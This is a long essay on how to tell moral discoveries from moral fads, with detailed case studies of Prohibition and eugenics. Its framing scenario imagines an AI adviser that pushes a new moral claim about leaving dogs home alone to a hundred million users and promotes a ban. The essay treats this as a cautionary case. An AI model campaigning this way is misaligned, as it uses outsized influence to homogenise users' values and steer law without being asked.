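# Mistaken Moral Crusades and AI Advisers: Telling a Moral Discovery from a Moral Fad

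## What a mistaken moral crusade is and why AI advisers raise the question

A moral crusade is an organised campaign to make people recognise some practice as a serious wrong and to stop it. The movement to abolish slavery was a moral crusade, and it was right. The supporters of four other crusades also presented them as moral progress, and most people now judge those four to have been errors, in whole or in part:

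- Eugenics, from about 1900 to the 1940s and later in places: governments sterilised people by force to keep supposedly inferior traits out of the population.
- Prohibition, 1920 to 1933: the United States banned the making and sale of alcoholic drink in its constitution.
- The satanic abuse panic, 1980s and early 1990s: therapists, police and prosecutors pursued people for abusing children in satanic rituals that never took place.
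- Coercive population control, mainly from the 1970s to 2015: governments, above all in India and China, overrode people's choices about having children in order to slow population growth.

A mistaken moral crusade is hard to tell from a right one while it is still under way. AI advisers are AI systems that many people consult about what is true, what matters or what to do. They make it harder to tell the two kinds of crusade apart, because one system can put the same new moral claim to a great many people at once.

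Suppose an AI adviser with a hundred million users begins telling them that leaving a dog home alone during the workday is a grave wrong. It brings this up when people ask about puppies or commuting. It speaks confidently, cites studies of distress in solitary dogs, and recommends a law barring people who work away from home from owning dogs. Within a month, newspapers are printing owners' confessions and a legislator has drafted the bill. A dog owner who has never thought about this now has to decide what to think.

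The scene is invented, but people do ask AI systems moral questions. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that by May 2026, 65 per cent of US adults had used a large language model (the kind of system behind AI chatbots) in the past week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) sorts the personal questions that users bring to these systems into four types, one of which is a request for a verdict on what is right. In a Social Market Foundation poll covered by Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*, more than half of the British adults who had asked an AI for personal or relationship advice found it more helpful than their friends or family. Most people still say they would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but a Wharton study described in Penn Today's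 *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* found that attitudes change once people see how good the advice can be.

Cheng and colleagues warn that if many people defer to the same few AI systems, the companies behind them will gain outsized influence over values, and people's judgments will grow more alike. They did not measure this effect but give it as a reason to study the habit. In its published guidance for its model Claude, the AI company Anthropic likewise cautions that nudging so many people towards Claude's own views could have an outsized effect on society. It also hopes that where Claude sees further in ethics than people do, Claude will help them see better. An adviser that could improve people's moral views in this way could also start a mistaken crusade like eugenics.

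### Crusades, panics, discoveries and fads

A campaign can be a moral crusade whether or not it is right. It may spread a moral discovery, which is the recognition of a real wrong that most people had overlooked or accepted. Or it may spread a moral fad, which is a moral concern that wins wide support on bad grounds and that people later abandon for that reason. A movement's allies are a poor guide to which of these it is spreading. *From Prohibition to Regulation* points out that American temperance, the movement that led to Prohibition, was at the forefront of nineteenth-century social reform and had close ties to antislavery and women's rights.

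Good intentions don't show whether a crusade is right, either. The sociologist Howard Becker, in *Outsiders* (1963), coined the term "moral entrepreneurs" for the people who create rules about right conduct and the people who enforce them. In his account, crusaders such as the prohibitionists see others as fallen and try to help them, so the wish to help is as common in bad crusades as in good ones. An AI adviser that campaigned for the dogs would be acting as a rule creator.

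A moral panic is a burst of public alarm about a threat to society, out of proportion to the evidence for it. Stanley Cohen developed the idea in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the reaction to seaside disturbances by two English youth groups, the Mods and the Rockers. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, quotes his description of the usual course. Some group or condition comes to count as "a threat to societal values and interests", the mass media present it in stereotypes, editors, bishops and politicians man the barricades, accredited experts pronounce, and then the thing fades or goes under. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later reduced this to five criteria:

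1. Concern: some reported conduct or event causes anxiety.
2. Hostility: the public treats the supposed culprits as "folk devils".
3. Consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified.
4. Disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat from it.
5. Volatility: the alarm breaks out suddenly and can vanish as fast.

Garland adds two more, a strain of moral soul-searching and the sense that the conduct is a symptom of some wider decay.

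Only disproportionality helps much in distinguishing a mistaken alarm from a justified one. The public reaction to news of a real atrocity would also be anxious, hostile, united, sudden and full of soul-searching. But judging proportion requires knowing how large the threat is, and that is usually what people disagree about. *Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009) distinguishes imaginary threats, such as satanic ritual abuse, from real but overstated ones, such as methamphetamine, a harmful drug that news reports said caused "instant addiction". Ordinary child abuse, as Garland notes, is real, and an initial panic may have helped to force it onto the political agenda. A person who dismissed every accusation of child abuse in 1985 because the satanic ones were absurd would have been badly wrong.

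### Why new moral claims deserve a hearing

The main argument against ignoring new moral claims altogether, as the dog owner might prefer to do after four such failures, comes from the philosopher Evan Williams. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams 2015) argues that we are probably taking part in a moral catastrophe without knowing it. It defines a moral catastrophe as serious wrongdoing (nearer to death or slavery than to insult) that is large in scale and for which much of society shares responsibility.

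Williams has two arguments. The inductive one starts with the observation that almost every society before ours practised some grave wrong, and many of the people involved sincerely thought well of themselves. The Romans prided themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. Williams's parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted, so if today's values are correct, his generation was the first to find them obvious. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if that generation had also got everything else right.

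The disjunctive argument does not rely on history. Suppose that for each of fifteen practices, including the imprisonment rate, the neglect of the world's poor and the slaughter of animals, we are 95 per cent confident that it is not a catastrophe. If the fifteen judgments are independent, the chance that all of them are right is 0.95 to the fifteenth power, or about 46 per cent. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore about 54 per cent.

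Williams calls these figures conservative because the full list would be longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other (we cannot be punishing criminals both too harshly and too leniently), both of which raise the chance of error. But our moral judgments share sources, such as a common upbringing and common habits of argument, so they may tend to be right or wrong together, which would lower that chance. Williams does not discuss this. If all fifteen judgments were right or wrong together, the chance of any error would be only 5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence in each is also an assumption. The argument still supports a looser conclusion, that confidence about each practice does not add up to confidence about all of them. Williams also assumes moral realism, the view that there are moral facts which a whole society can get wrong.

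None of this makes any particular accusation likely. Even on Williams's numbers, each of the fifteen still has a probability of only 5 per cent, so "society is probably wrong about something" is a reason to consider the claim about dogs but not to accept it. A later online post that borrows Williams's title, *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, endorses the argument but bases the conclusion mostly on factory farming already being such a catastrophe, a specific claim that needs specific evidence.

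Williams concludes that, since nobody knows which practice is the catastrophe, a society should put its effort into learning faster and keeping its laws easy to change, for instance with clauses that make a law lapse unless legislators renew it. He singles out Prohibition as an example of what to avoid, because its supporters wrote the ban itself into the constitution. But an argument for moral vigilance can also turn into a crusade. Williams contemplates "war-scale sacrifice" for the sake of intellectual progress, including less privacy and less medical care for the old and dying, and he concedes that such measures might need reversing one day.

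### False alarms and misses

Someone judging a new moral claim can act on a claim that is wrong, which is a false alarm, or fail to act on one that is right, which is a miss. In the dog case, a false alarm takes dogs away from people who did no harm, and a miss leaves a great many dogs in misery every weekday.

Guarding against false alarms (accepting wrong moral claims) raises the risk of misses (rejecting right ones), and vice versa. Suppose that ten of a hundred new moral claims are right. A lenient judge accepts nine of the right claims and thirty of the wrong ones, making one miss and thirty false alarms. A strict judge accepts five of each, making five misses and five false alarms. If both judges have the same evidence, changing the standard only trades one kind of error for the other. Better evidence can reduce both, so a check is useful only if it gives the judge new information about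 the claim, which general suspicion doesn't do because it only makes the standard stricter.

How much evidence to require before acting depends on how bad each kind of error would be. If a miss would be four times as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense once the claim is more than 20 per cent likely to be true. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. A milder response makes a false alarm less harmful, so weaker evidence is enough to justify it.

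Doing nothing is not a safe default, because, as Williams points out, a society can be catastrophically wrong in either direction on many questions. It may fight too many foreign wars, or too few to rescue people from tyrants. On abortion, if fetuses have a full right to life, the United States has tolerated about a million killings a year. If they have no such right, a culture that teaches otherwise has pressured huge numbers of women into taking on unnecessary burdens.

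### Four ways a crusade can be wrong

*Avoiding Moral Fads?* is an online post from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It looks back at eugenics, the lobotomy (whose inventor won a Nobel Prize) and recovered memory therapy, which claimed to uncover buried memories of childhood abuse but in fact created false ones. Respected scientists and doctors backed all three. The author would like to say that effective altruists would have rejected eugenics even then, but isn't confident that they would have. One reader replied that most effective altruists would very likely have supported it in some form.

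Another reply is more useful. A firm rule against harming people without their consent, this reader observed, would have stopped forced sterilisation. It would have done nothing against recovered memory therapy, because anyone who believes that the therapy works sees only guilty people brought to justice. Sound morals do not protect a person from bad facts. It helps, then, to take a crusade apart and ask where it could fail:

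- A false factual premise. The moral conclusion rests on a claim about how the world is, and the claim is untrue. Perhaps most dogs sleep until their owners come home.
- Unreliable testimony. The evidence consists of what people report, and the way someone questioned them shaped the reports. An adviser that asks owners whether their dog seems heartbroken will collect a lot of heartbreak.
- A bad moral principle. The facts hold, but the claim about right, wrong or value that turns them into a conclusion does not. Any distress to an animal, say, outweighs any benefit to its owner.
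- A harmful remedy. The wrong is real, and the law or campaign against it does more damage than it prevents, as when a ban on ownership fills the shelters.

Prohibition is the clearest case of a disputed remedy for a real harm. The satanic abuse panic is the clearest case of a crusade based on unreliable testimony. Eugenics combined false claims about heredity with the principle that the state may decide who is fit to have children. Population control responded to real population growth, but governments were wrong about what that growth entitled them to do.

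### What it means to call a crusade an error

These verdicts should cause some unease, because the people who reach them have moral views of their own. Garland observes that sociologists seldom use the label "moral panic" for a concern they share. He cites Philip Jenkins, who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were exaggerated and set out to show the same of child pornography on the internet. Jenkins found so much of it, and so much worse than he expected, that he used the resulting book to try to raise the alarm instead. Political loyalties also affect how people apply the label. Goode and Ben-Yehuda remark that American conservatives are more likely to see a threat in flag burning, and liberals in hate speech.

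Some of this can be resolved. Garland holds that the factual questions in such a dispute have answers investigators can find, but that differing moral judgments are largely unavoidable. Goode, defending the concept of moral panic in an article on the LSD scare of the 1960s, points to the scare's sensational anecdotes and to claims that were bogus whatever one thinks of LSD.

Of the four verdicts, the one on satanic abuse is the most secure, because it needs hardly any moral premise. The people who wanted to punish the abusers would have had to agree that they had made a terrible mistake once they learned that the rituals never happened. Much of eugenics fails the same test, but not all of it. A eugenicist who gave up the bad genetics might still have held that the state may sterilise people for the common good, and anyone who calls that view wrong is making a moral judgment and has to defend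 it as one.

Prohibition is the most disputed example of a mistaken moral crusade. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Temperance and Prohibition in America*, object to its use as the "dreadful example" that opponents of any similar law can invoke. They argue that repeal turned the partisan tracts of the 1920s into accepted opinion, which historians inherited. When scholars returned to the subject in the 1960s, Andrew Sinclair treated the movement as a kind of paranoia and Joseph Gusfield, more fairly, as a middle-class defence of lost status. Aaron and Musto admire Gusfield's work but complain that the focus on what the movement symbolised drew attention away from what it tried to do about drinking and how well that worked. The losing side of a moral conflict rarely writes its accepted history, so people can mistake a crusade's political failure for proof that it was wrong.

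Saying that morality has moved on doesn't help either. Anthropic's guidance for Claude leaves open whether ethical truth is a universal ethics that binds every rational agent, a consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they developed, or, if neither exists, the guidance's own ideals after further reflection. On all three views, current majority opinion is evidence about ethical truth but can be mistaken.

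### The order of the checks

The dog owner can examine the adviser's claim in a fixed order, first separating the harm from the remedy, because campaigners who have proved the harm often speak as if they had also proved the remedy. The owner can then take questions of fact before questions of principle, since they are easier to settle.

1. Separate the harm from the remedy.
2. Check the facts, and the experts who vouch for them.
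3. Check how anyone obtained the testimony.
4. Test the moral principle itself.
5. Count how many people reached the same judgment independently.
6. Find out how far the AI adviser has moved opinion, its user's included.
7. Try the same checks on movements that were right, since a set of checks that would have turned away the abolitionists is too strict to use.
8. Choose a response that does limited harm if the claim turns out to be false.

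## Separate the harm from the remedy: Prohibition

A new moral claim often comes as a single demand, such as "leaving dogs alone all day is cruel and the law should stop it". This demand combines a factual premise (dogs left alone during the workday suffer badly), a moral principle (nobody should make an animal suffer badly for convenience) and a remedy (people who work away from home may not own dogs). The first check is to write down all three and judge each separately.

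Evidence for one of these statements seldom supports the others. The adviser's studies of distress in solitary dogs, however good, bear only on the factual premise. They don't show whether a ban would reduce the distress, what would happen to the dogs that owners gave up, or whether a midday walk would work just as well. An adviser that is as confident about the bill as about the distress has probably let its confidence about the distress carry over to the bill.

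American Prohibition is the best historical example for this check. Its supporters pointed to a real harm, and most of what went wrong came from the law meant to remedy it.

### The harm before 1920

Americans drank heavily in the early twentieth century. The historian J. S. Blocker reports in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006, reprinted by Skeptic) that consumption of pure alcohol per head rose by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, to 2.6 US gallons a year for each person of drinking age, the highest level since the Civil War. Each year about 15 in every 100,000 people died of cirrhosis, and about 10 in every 100,000 adults died of chronic alcoholism.

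The liquor trade made this worse. According to Aaron and Musto, brewers owned or controlled nearly 80 per cent of saloons and lent the keepers money on terms that drove them to sell as much as they could. At a dealers' convention in Ohio in 1874, one delegate recommended giving boys free drinks, since "nickels expended in treats to the boys now will return dollars". The trade also bought politicians. Eleven of the 24 aldermen New York City elected in 1890 kept saloons.

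Campaigners also made many false claims. Temperance lessons, which every state required in its schools by 1901, taught children that most beer drinkers die of dropsy and that alcohol burns the skin off the throat. Someone who recognized these claims as nonsense might have rejected the whole factual premise, including the true claim that alcohol causes cirrhosis. So we may also need to separate the premise's true claims from its false ones, which is the next check.

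### How the campaign won

Starting in 1873, hundreds of women in Ohio knelt, sang and prayed in the street outside saloons to make them close. Their crusade led to the founding of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union in 1874. Under Frances Willard, the Union campaigned for "home protection", arguing that men spent their wages in saloons and came home violent, and that their wives and children suffered as a result. The Union also worked for women's rights, prison reform and kindergartens, and it helped raise the age of consent, which had been ten in twenty states.

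Reformers tried milder remedies. In 1893 South Carolina closed its 613 licensed saloons and sold liquor through 146 state dispensaries, which opened for limited hours and required a signed request. The officials who ran them took rebates from distillers, and the state abolished the system in 1907. Prohibitionists concluded that partial measures could not work.

By then the Anti-Saloon League had taken over leadership of the movement. Its only issue was prohibition, so it backed any candidate of either main party who would vote dry, and it did not ask even its own members to give up drink. Aaron and Musto quote a legislator who told the League that he drank as much as ever but would stand with it because it had shown that the saloon's political power was a myth. Three states had prohibition in 1906 and 23 had it in 1916, 17 of them by direct popular vote. The movement promised employers sober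 and efficient workers, and promised progressives that it would protect workers from a predatory industry.

The League began its campaign for a constitutional amendment in 1913. The federal income tax introduced that year helped by making the government less dependent on liquor taxes, which had supplied about a third of its revenue, according to TribLive's *Prohibition politics*. The First World War helped a little by discrediting German-American brewers and their allies, but most of the state victories came before the United States entered the war. Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, the states ratified it by January 1919, and the ban began a year later.

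The remedy grew harsher as it moved toward becoming law. When Congressman Richmond Hobson presented an earlier version in 1914, it banned only manufacture and transport "for sale", and he assured the House that a man could still make liquor at home for his own use. The Critic's *Smashed stereotypes or revisionist reveries* points out that the League's 1917 text dropped the words "for sale". Congress wrote the Volstead Act, which put the amendment into effect, after the states had ratified it. The act counted any drink with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol as intoxicating, which astonished brewers who had expected ordinary beer to stay legal. Many people who had voted dry drank at home and had meant to close the saloons that other people used. As Blocker observes, neither the legislators nor the voters had known what kind of prohibition they were approving. A remedy whose details are still unwritten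 can turn out quite different from what its backers intend, so it makes sense to judge a proposal by the harshest version it would allow.

### A contest over status or a fight against exploitation

Historians disagree about what the prohibitionists wanted. *Class Politics and Status Politics*, an excerpt from the sociologist Joseph Gusfield's 1963 book *Symbolic Crusade*, distinguishes conflict over material resources (class politics) from conflict over prestige (status politics). In status politics, Gusfield writes, a legislative victory is "an act of deference to the victors and of degradation to the losers", whatever its practical results. On this reading, middle-class Protestants whose sober way of life was losing its authority used Prohibition to have it officially recognized as superior to that of Catholic immigrants in the cities. That would explain why Congress passed such a sweeping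 law but funded only 1,500 agents to enforce it.

The political scientist Mark Lawrence Schrad rejects this picture. In *Smashing the Liquor Machine* (2021), he argues that the movement targeted liquor sellers, not drinkers, and he calls prohibition "a progressive shield for marginalized, suffering, and oppressed peoples" (quoted in Christianity Today, 2021). Much of his evidence comes from abroad, where a quarrel between American Protestants and Catholics can't explain prohibition. In an essay excerpted in Bunk's *The Truth About Prohibition*, he notes that about a dozen other countries adopted it, including Norway, Turkey and the Russian empire, where Tolstoy and Lenin both condemned the tsar's profitable vodka monopoly.

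Schrad's case is weaker for the United States. The Critic's reviewer asks why a movement that opposed only the liquor trade would ban home brewing, and complains that the book sidelines the white Protestants who made up most of the League. Reason's *The Fuzzy Moral Line Between Drinkers and Bartenders* repeats John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century objection that a ban on selling drink is meant to stop people from drinking it, so it infringes the buyer's liberty, not the seller's.

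The dispute matters less than it seems for judging the claim itself. Drinkers died of cirrhosis even if Gusfield is right about the motives, and the law could have been a bad one even if Schrad is right. Their disagreement bears mainly on whether Prohibition rested on the principle that nobody should profit from selling an addictive product, or on the principle that one group's habits should set the rules for everyone, which is much harder to defend.

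### What the ban did

Nobody kept reliable figures for drinking during Prohibition, because most of the trade was illegal. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), therefore inferred consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, which rise and fall with drinking. They estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then rose over the next several years to between 60 and 70 per cent, and hardly changed at repeal.

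Such estimates depend heavily on the proxies and on what researchers compare them with. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that the ban had a modest effect and might even have increased drinking, perhaps because bootleggers escaped taxes and regulations and so could sell cheaply. However, Aaron and Musto report that by 1928 beer cost six times as much as it had twelve years earlier, and gin five times as much. They say working-class drinking fell most, since a quart of gin cost $5.90 when the average family earned $2,600 a year. Even Gusfield, who emphasized Prohibition's symbolic meaning, estimated that it reduced drinking overall by between a third and a half.

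A simple before-and-after comparison can overstate how much Prohibition reduced deaths from cirrhosis. Among men, the death rate fell from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929, and many writers have credited Prohibition with a drop of about half. But Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that the rate had been falling since 1908 and had almost reached its low point by 1919, the year before the ban began. They compared death rates across states and years, allowing for state prohibition laws and other influences, and estimated that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. Wartime restrictions on alcohol may account for part of the earlier fall.

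Repeal supplied better evidence, because it did not happen everywhere at once. Counties and states could choose to stay dry, and by 1935 about 990 counties had done so. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) compares counties that went wet, dry counties with a wet neighbour, and dry counties among other dry counties. Infant mortality rose by 4.0 per cent in the wet counties and by 4.7 per cent in the dry counties with wet neighbours, where people could drive across the border to buy alcohol. These increases imply 26,960 infant deaths that might be due to repeal.

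The likely cause is drinking during pregnancy, which few people then knew to be dangerous. But no records exist of how much these mothers drank, so the researchers had to assume that link. The total also depends on the method, since Jacks and colleagues estimated 13,665 deaths in their 2017 version. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, by some of the same economists, fits the same explanation. People born in wet states in the 1930s had a death rate 3.3 per cent higher between 1990 and 2004 than people born in dry ones.

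The ban also caused deaths, which must be weighed against these gains. Bootleggers sold diverted industrial alcohol as liquor, although manufacturers had denatured it (made it undrinkable, often with poisons). According to census figures, deaths from denatured and wood alcohol peaked at 369 in 1920 and were almost level afterwards. The real toll was probably higher. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that when cities allowed alcohol sales again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes, a category that includes poisonings, fell by 11.6 per cent. Even so, they think repeal probably harmed public health on balance in those years, because of the infant deaths.

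Prohibition's effect on homicide is less clear. Aaron and Musto find no convincing evidence of a crime wave, despite the popular association with gangsters, and note that homicide rose fastest between 1900 and 1910. An earlier version of the urban study linked repeal to a 14.7 per cent fall in homicide, but the later summary omits that result. Both findings can be true, since homicide might have risen before 1920 for other reasons and Prohibition might still have kept it higher than it would have been otherwise.

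Prohibition also did harm that doesn't appear in death rates. In 1921 the government fired 100 of its New York enforcement agents at one time for misconduct. Drink cases clogged the courts. The Newberry Library's account of enforcement in Illinois describes how the Ku Klux Klan used the law as a pretext for pursuing immigrants and Catholics, and drew between two and five million members by 1925.

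### The case that it partly worked

Blocker argues that historians should assess Prohibition as a public health measure, and that by this standard it partly succeeded. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. After repeal, when tax records resumed, Americans drank 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person each year, less than half the pre-Prohibition level, and they did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s. In 1939, 42 per cent of poll respondents said they did not drink. Blocker infers that part of a generation learned to do without alcohol because of Prohibition.

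Blocker acknowledges that the Depression complicates this, because poor families buy less drink whether or not it is legal. His better evidence is that consumption stayed below its pre-Prohibition peak through the prosperous 1950s. Miron and Zwiebel describe a quicker recovery in consumption after repeal, so how long the effect lasted remains in dispute. In a note to the reprint, written nearly twenty years after the article, Blocker says newer research has left him confident of his main argument.

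Even if he is right, a health benefit doesn't by itself justify the ban, because a milder policy might have achieved most of it. Schrad (2007) points out in *Constitutional Blemishes* that national prohibition was only one of a range of available alcohol policies. From 1916 the British government ran the drink trade around Carlisle. It cut the number of outlets from 203 to 69, stopped Sunday sales and served food, and drunkenness fell rapidly. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* concludes that partial prohibitions can bring substantial health benefits at an acceptable social cost. Blocker concedes that an American law permitting beer and light wine might have survived. South Carolina's corrupt dispensaries are a reason for some doubt, but one state running a milder system badly doesn't show that only a total ban could work.

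### What changed voters' minds

The elections of the 1920s don't show that Prohibition's failings had turned the public against it. In 1928, after eight years of bootleggers and bribed agents, voters chose Herbert Hoover, a supporter of the ban, as president. Eighty of the 96 senators and 43 of the 48 governors also supported it. Clarence Darrow, the country's best-known trial lawyer and a fierce opponent of the law, called repeal "pure nonsense" because thirteen small states could block it.

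Then the economy collapsed and income tax receipts fell. A legal liquor trade could provide jobs and revenue. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, a lobby financed by rich businessmen, had complained for years about lost liberty and rising crime, with little effect at the polls. It now argued that liquor taxes would have brought in almost eleven billion dollars by 1931. Franklin Roosevelt campaigned on repeal in 1932 and had Congress legalise beer within weeks of taking office. Voters elected special state conventions to decide on the Twenty-first Amendment, with about 15 million voting for repeal and 4 million against. National Prohibition ended on 5 December 1933, nearly fourteen years after it began, though the last state ban lasted until 1966.

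The speed of the final year makes Prohibition look easier to undo than it was. The ban was in the constitution, and it took the worst depression in American history to remove it. Whether a remedy is easy to undo therefore deserves its own check. Repeal is also poor evidence about the moral claim, because most of the voters who switched after 1928 did so because they needed work and their governments needed money, not because they had learned anything new about cirrhosis or the rights of drinkers.

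Even so, people soon read the vote as a moral verdict. The Catholic weekly America (1933) approvingly quoted an archbishop who blamed Prohibition for murder, bribery, the demoralisation of youth and even an increase in drunkenness. The last charge was probably false for the country as a whole.

### The claim in three parts

Written out, the prohibitionists' case looks like this:

| Part of the claim | What prohibitionists held | How it stands up |
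|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | Heavy drinking, and a trade that promotes it, kills drinkers and ruins families. | Largely true, though campaigners added false medical claims. |
| Moral principle | The state may stop people from selling a product that does this much harm. | Still disputed. Mill's objection is that the ban overrides the buyer's choice. |
| Remedy | The constitution should ban nearly all making, transport and sale of alcoholic drink. | It reduced drinking, but at a high cost in corruption, poisonings and liberty, and milder laws were available. |

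A careful voter in 1918 could have accepted the first row, gone either way on the second and still rejected the third. Prohibitionists constantly answered doubts about the law with another description of the harm, as campaigners still do, and the voter would have had to resist that argument. Drunken men beating their wives was a reason to do something about drink, but it gave no reason to prefer a constitutional ban to the Carlisle system.

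### When a failed remedy discredits a true concern

The same confusion can lead people who see a remedy fail to decide that there was never much of a problem, as many Americans did after 1933. The word "temperance", which had once meant moderation, now suggested fanaticism. According to Blocker, medical researchers who wanted to distance themselves from the prohibitionists denied links between drinking and disease that their predecessors had accepted. *The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* describes the 1930s through the 1960s as an era in which the country generally ignored alcohol-related problems. Meanwhile, several states had gone into the liquor business and needed the sales.

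Attention moved from alcohol to alcoholics. Alcoholics Anonymous, founded in 1935, distinguished compulsive drinkers from normal ones, who could control their drinking. This distinction won sympathy for alcoholics, but it also implied that everyone else could drink without worry. The US Surgeon General did not warn pregnant women about alcohol until 1981. Philip Cook, a scholar of alcohol policy quoted by REDEF, says that people concluded from Prohibition that controlling the availability of alcohol does not work. The studies of consumption and infant deaths suggest that this conclusion was wrong, and acting on it may have caused more deaths than the poisoned liquor did.

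The three-way split guards against this mistake only if the judge goes back to the other two statements after rejecting the remedy. It can also be abused. A brewer in 1910 could have agreed in every debate that drunkenness was terrible and then found a fault in each proposed law. Leaving things as they are is also a possible remedy, and the judge has to compare it with the others in the same way.

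The dog owner may well find the proposed ban on ownership absurd, and may be right. But the owner could then easily dismiss the adviser without finding out how the dog spends the day while they are at work.

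## Check the facts and the experts who vouch for them: eugenics

An owner with a camera can find out how one dog spends the day, but it is harder to find out whether most dogs suffer when they are alone. The owner can't study several hundred dogs, so must trust the people who did, and trust that the AI adviser has understood them. Epistemic deference means believing something because a person or body one regards as an authority says so. Nobody can do without it, since we learned most of what we know about medicine or history that way.

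Eugenics shows the danger of deferring to experts, because many of its authorities were real scientists, including some founders of modern genetics and statistics. They told legislators that mental disability was mostly a simple hereditary defect, which was false, and relied on that claim to argue that sterilisation could make it rare.

### From Galton to the sterilisation laws

Francis Galton, an English polymath who studied heredity, coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. It means improving the biological quality of a population by influencing who has children. The idea gained influence after 1900, when biologists rediscovered Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel had found that a single hereditary factor, which we now call a gene, could decide a trait. Some genes are recessive, meaning the trait appears only in offspring that inherit a copy from each parent. A person with one copy is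 a carrier, who does not show the trait but can pass the gene on.

The American movement's scientific leader was Charles Davenport, a biologist and member of the National Academy of Sciences. *Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) describes how Davenport ran the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, with money first from the Harriman family and later from the Carnegie Institution. Field workers collected family histories, and the office's superintendent, Harry Laughlin, testified to Congress about the supposed inferiority of immigrants from southern and eastern Europe. In 1912 Davenport predicted that if society kept "defectives" apart during their reproductive years, a single generation would reduce their number "to practically nothing".

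The psychologist Henry Goddard supplied the most famous evidence. He worked at a New Jersey school for "feeble-minded" children, a loose label for people whom doctors or teachers judged mentally below normal. His book *The Kallikak Family* (1912) traced two lines of descent from a Revolutionary War soldier, whom he gave the pseudonym Martin Kallikak. Futility Closet's *Let This Be a Lesson* (2006) reprints a summary of the figures. Kallikak's son by a feeble-minded girl he met in a tavern had 480 known descendants, of whom 143 were supposedly feeble-minded and 24 alcoholics. Kallikak later married a respectable woman, and Goddard reported that nearly all of the 496 descendants from that marriage were normal.

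Legislators acted on such claims. The philosopher R. A. Wilson counts 35 North American jurisdictions that passed sterilisation laws between 1900 and 1950. The laws were aimed chiefly at feeble-mindedness, epilepsy and criminality. Virginia passed one in 1924 and chose a young woman named Carrie Buck to test it in court. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927), and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." Historians later examined school records and found no sign that Buck or her daughter was mentally disabled.

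Germany's Nazi government passed a compulsory sterilisation law in 1933. Historians usually estimate that German doctors sterilised about 400,000 people under it, and that the regime went on to murder some 250,000 disabled and mentally ill patients. American surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people. According to an essay in the magazine *America*, Virginia's law became a model for the German system, and forced sterilisation in the United States continued until at least 1973.

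### Why it looked like progress

Fuller (2018), in *Progressive eugenics is hardly history*, writes that people around the world, including in Mexico, Iran and China, embraced eugenics mainly as part of a progressive programme. Fuller has some sympathy with their aims, but the membership lists support the claim. Lawrence Goldman, introducing *R. A. Fisher's comment on Otmar von Verschuer in 1948* by the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards, notes that John Maynard Keynes was treasurer of the Cambridge student eugenics society when the future statistician Ronald Fisher chaired it. In Kansas, the state presidents of the women's clubs, the parent-teacher association and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union all sat on the Commission on Provision for the Feeble-minded. Its members asked whether they knew enough to act, and answered in *The Kallikaks of Kansas*, "We know too much to delay longer."

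Supporters of eugenics appealed to kindness, science and thrift, often all at once. *The Sterilization of Mental Defectives*, a 1926 journal article, recommends preventing mental defect for the sake of happiness, efficiency and "Eugenics and progress", and "even as a plain business proposition". Left-wing biologists disliked the movement's snobbery but often shared its goal. J. B. S. Haldane complained in 1924 that many eugenists opposed helping the children of the poor, but he never gave up hope for a eugenics guided by science.

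The experts were sometimes more cautious in print than the campaigners. Popenoe (1918), in the preface to a eugenics textbook, conceded that much of the programme "must be tentative". But sterilisation was permanent, and legislators passed laws for it without waiting for the experiments that the preface called for.

In its scientific form, the argument for sterilisation needed five claims:

1. Feeble-mindedness is one condition, which doctors can recognise.
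2. A single recessive gene causes it.
3. Feeble-minded people have more children than others, so the condition is spreading.
4. If they have no children, it will soon become rare.
5. The state may sterilise people to bring this about.

Only the last is a moral principle. Scientists could investigate the other four, and some did while most of the laws were still new.

### How fast sterilisation could work

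Given the second claim, the fourth is a matter of arithmetic. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene in the population that are the faulty, recessive version. If people pair at random, a share q² of children inherit two faulty copies and have the condition. If 1 person in 100 has it, q² is 0.01 and q is 0.1. Another 18 people in 100, or 2q(1 − q), are carriers.

Now suppose that the state keeps every affected person from having children. That leaves 99 potential parents, of whom 18, or 2 in 11, are carriers. Both partners are carriers in 4 couples out of 121, and a quarter of those couples' children are affected. So the next generation has 1 case in 121 people, a fall of about 17 per cent. If q₀ is the starting frequency, the frequency after n generations is q₀/(1 + nq₀), which here is 1/(10 + n). Squaring it gives the share of people affected:

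| Generations | People affected | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | none |
| 1 | 1 in 121 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 in 169 | 41% |
| 22 | about 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 90 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| 306 | about 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |

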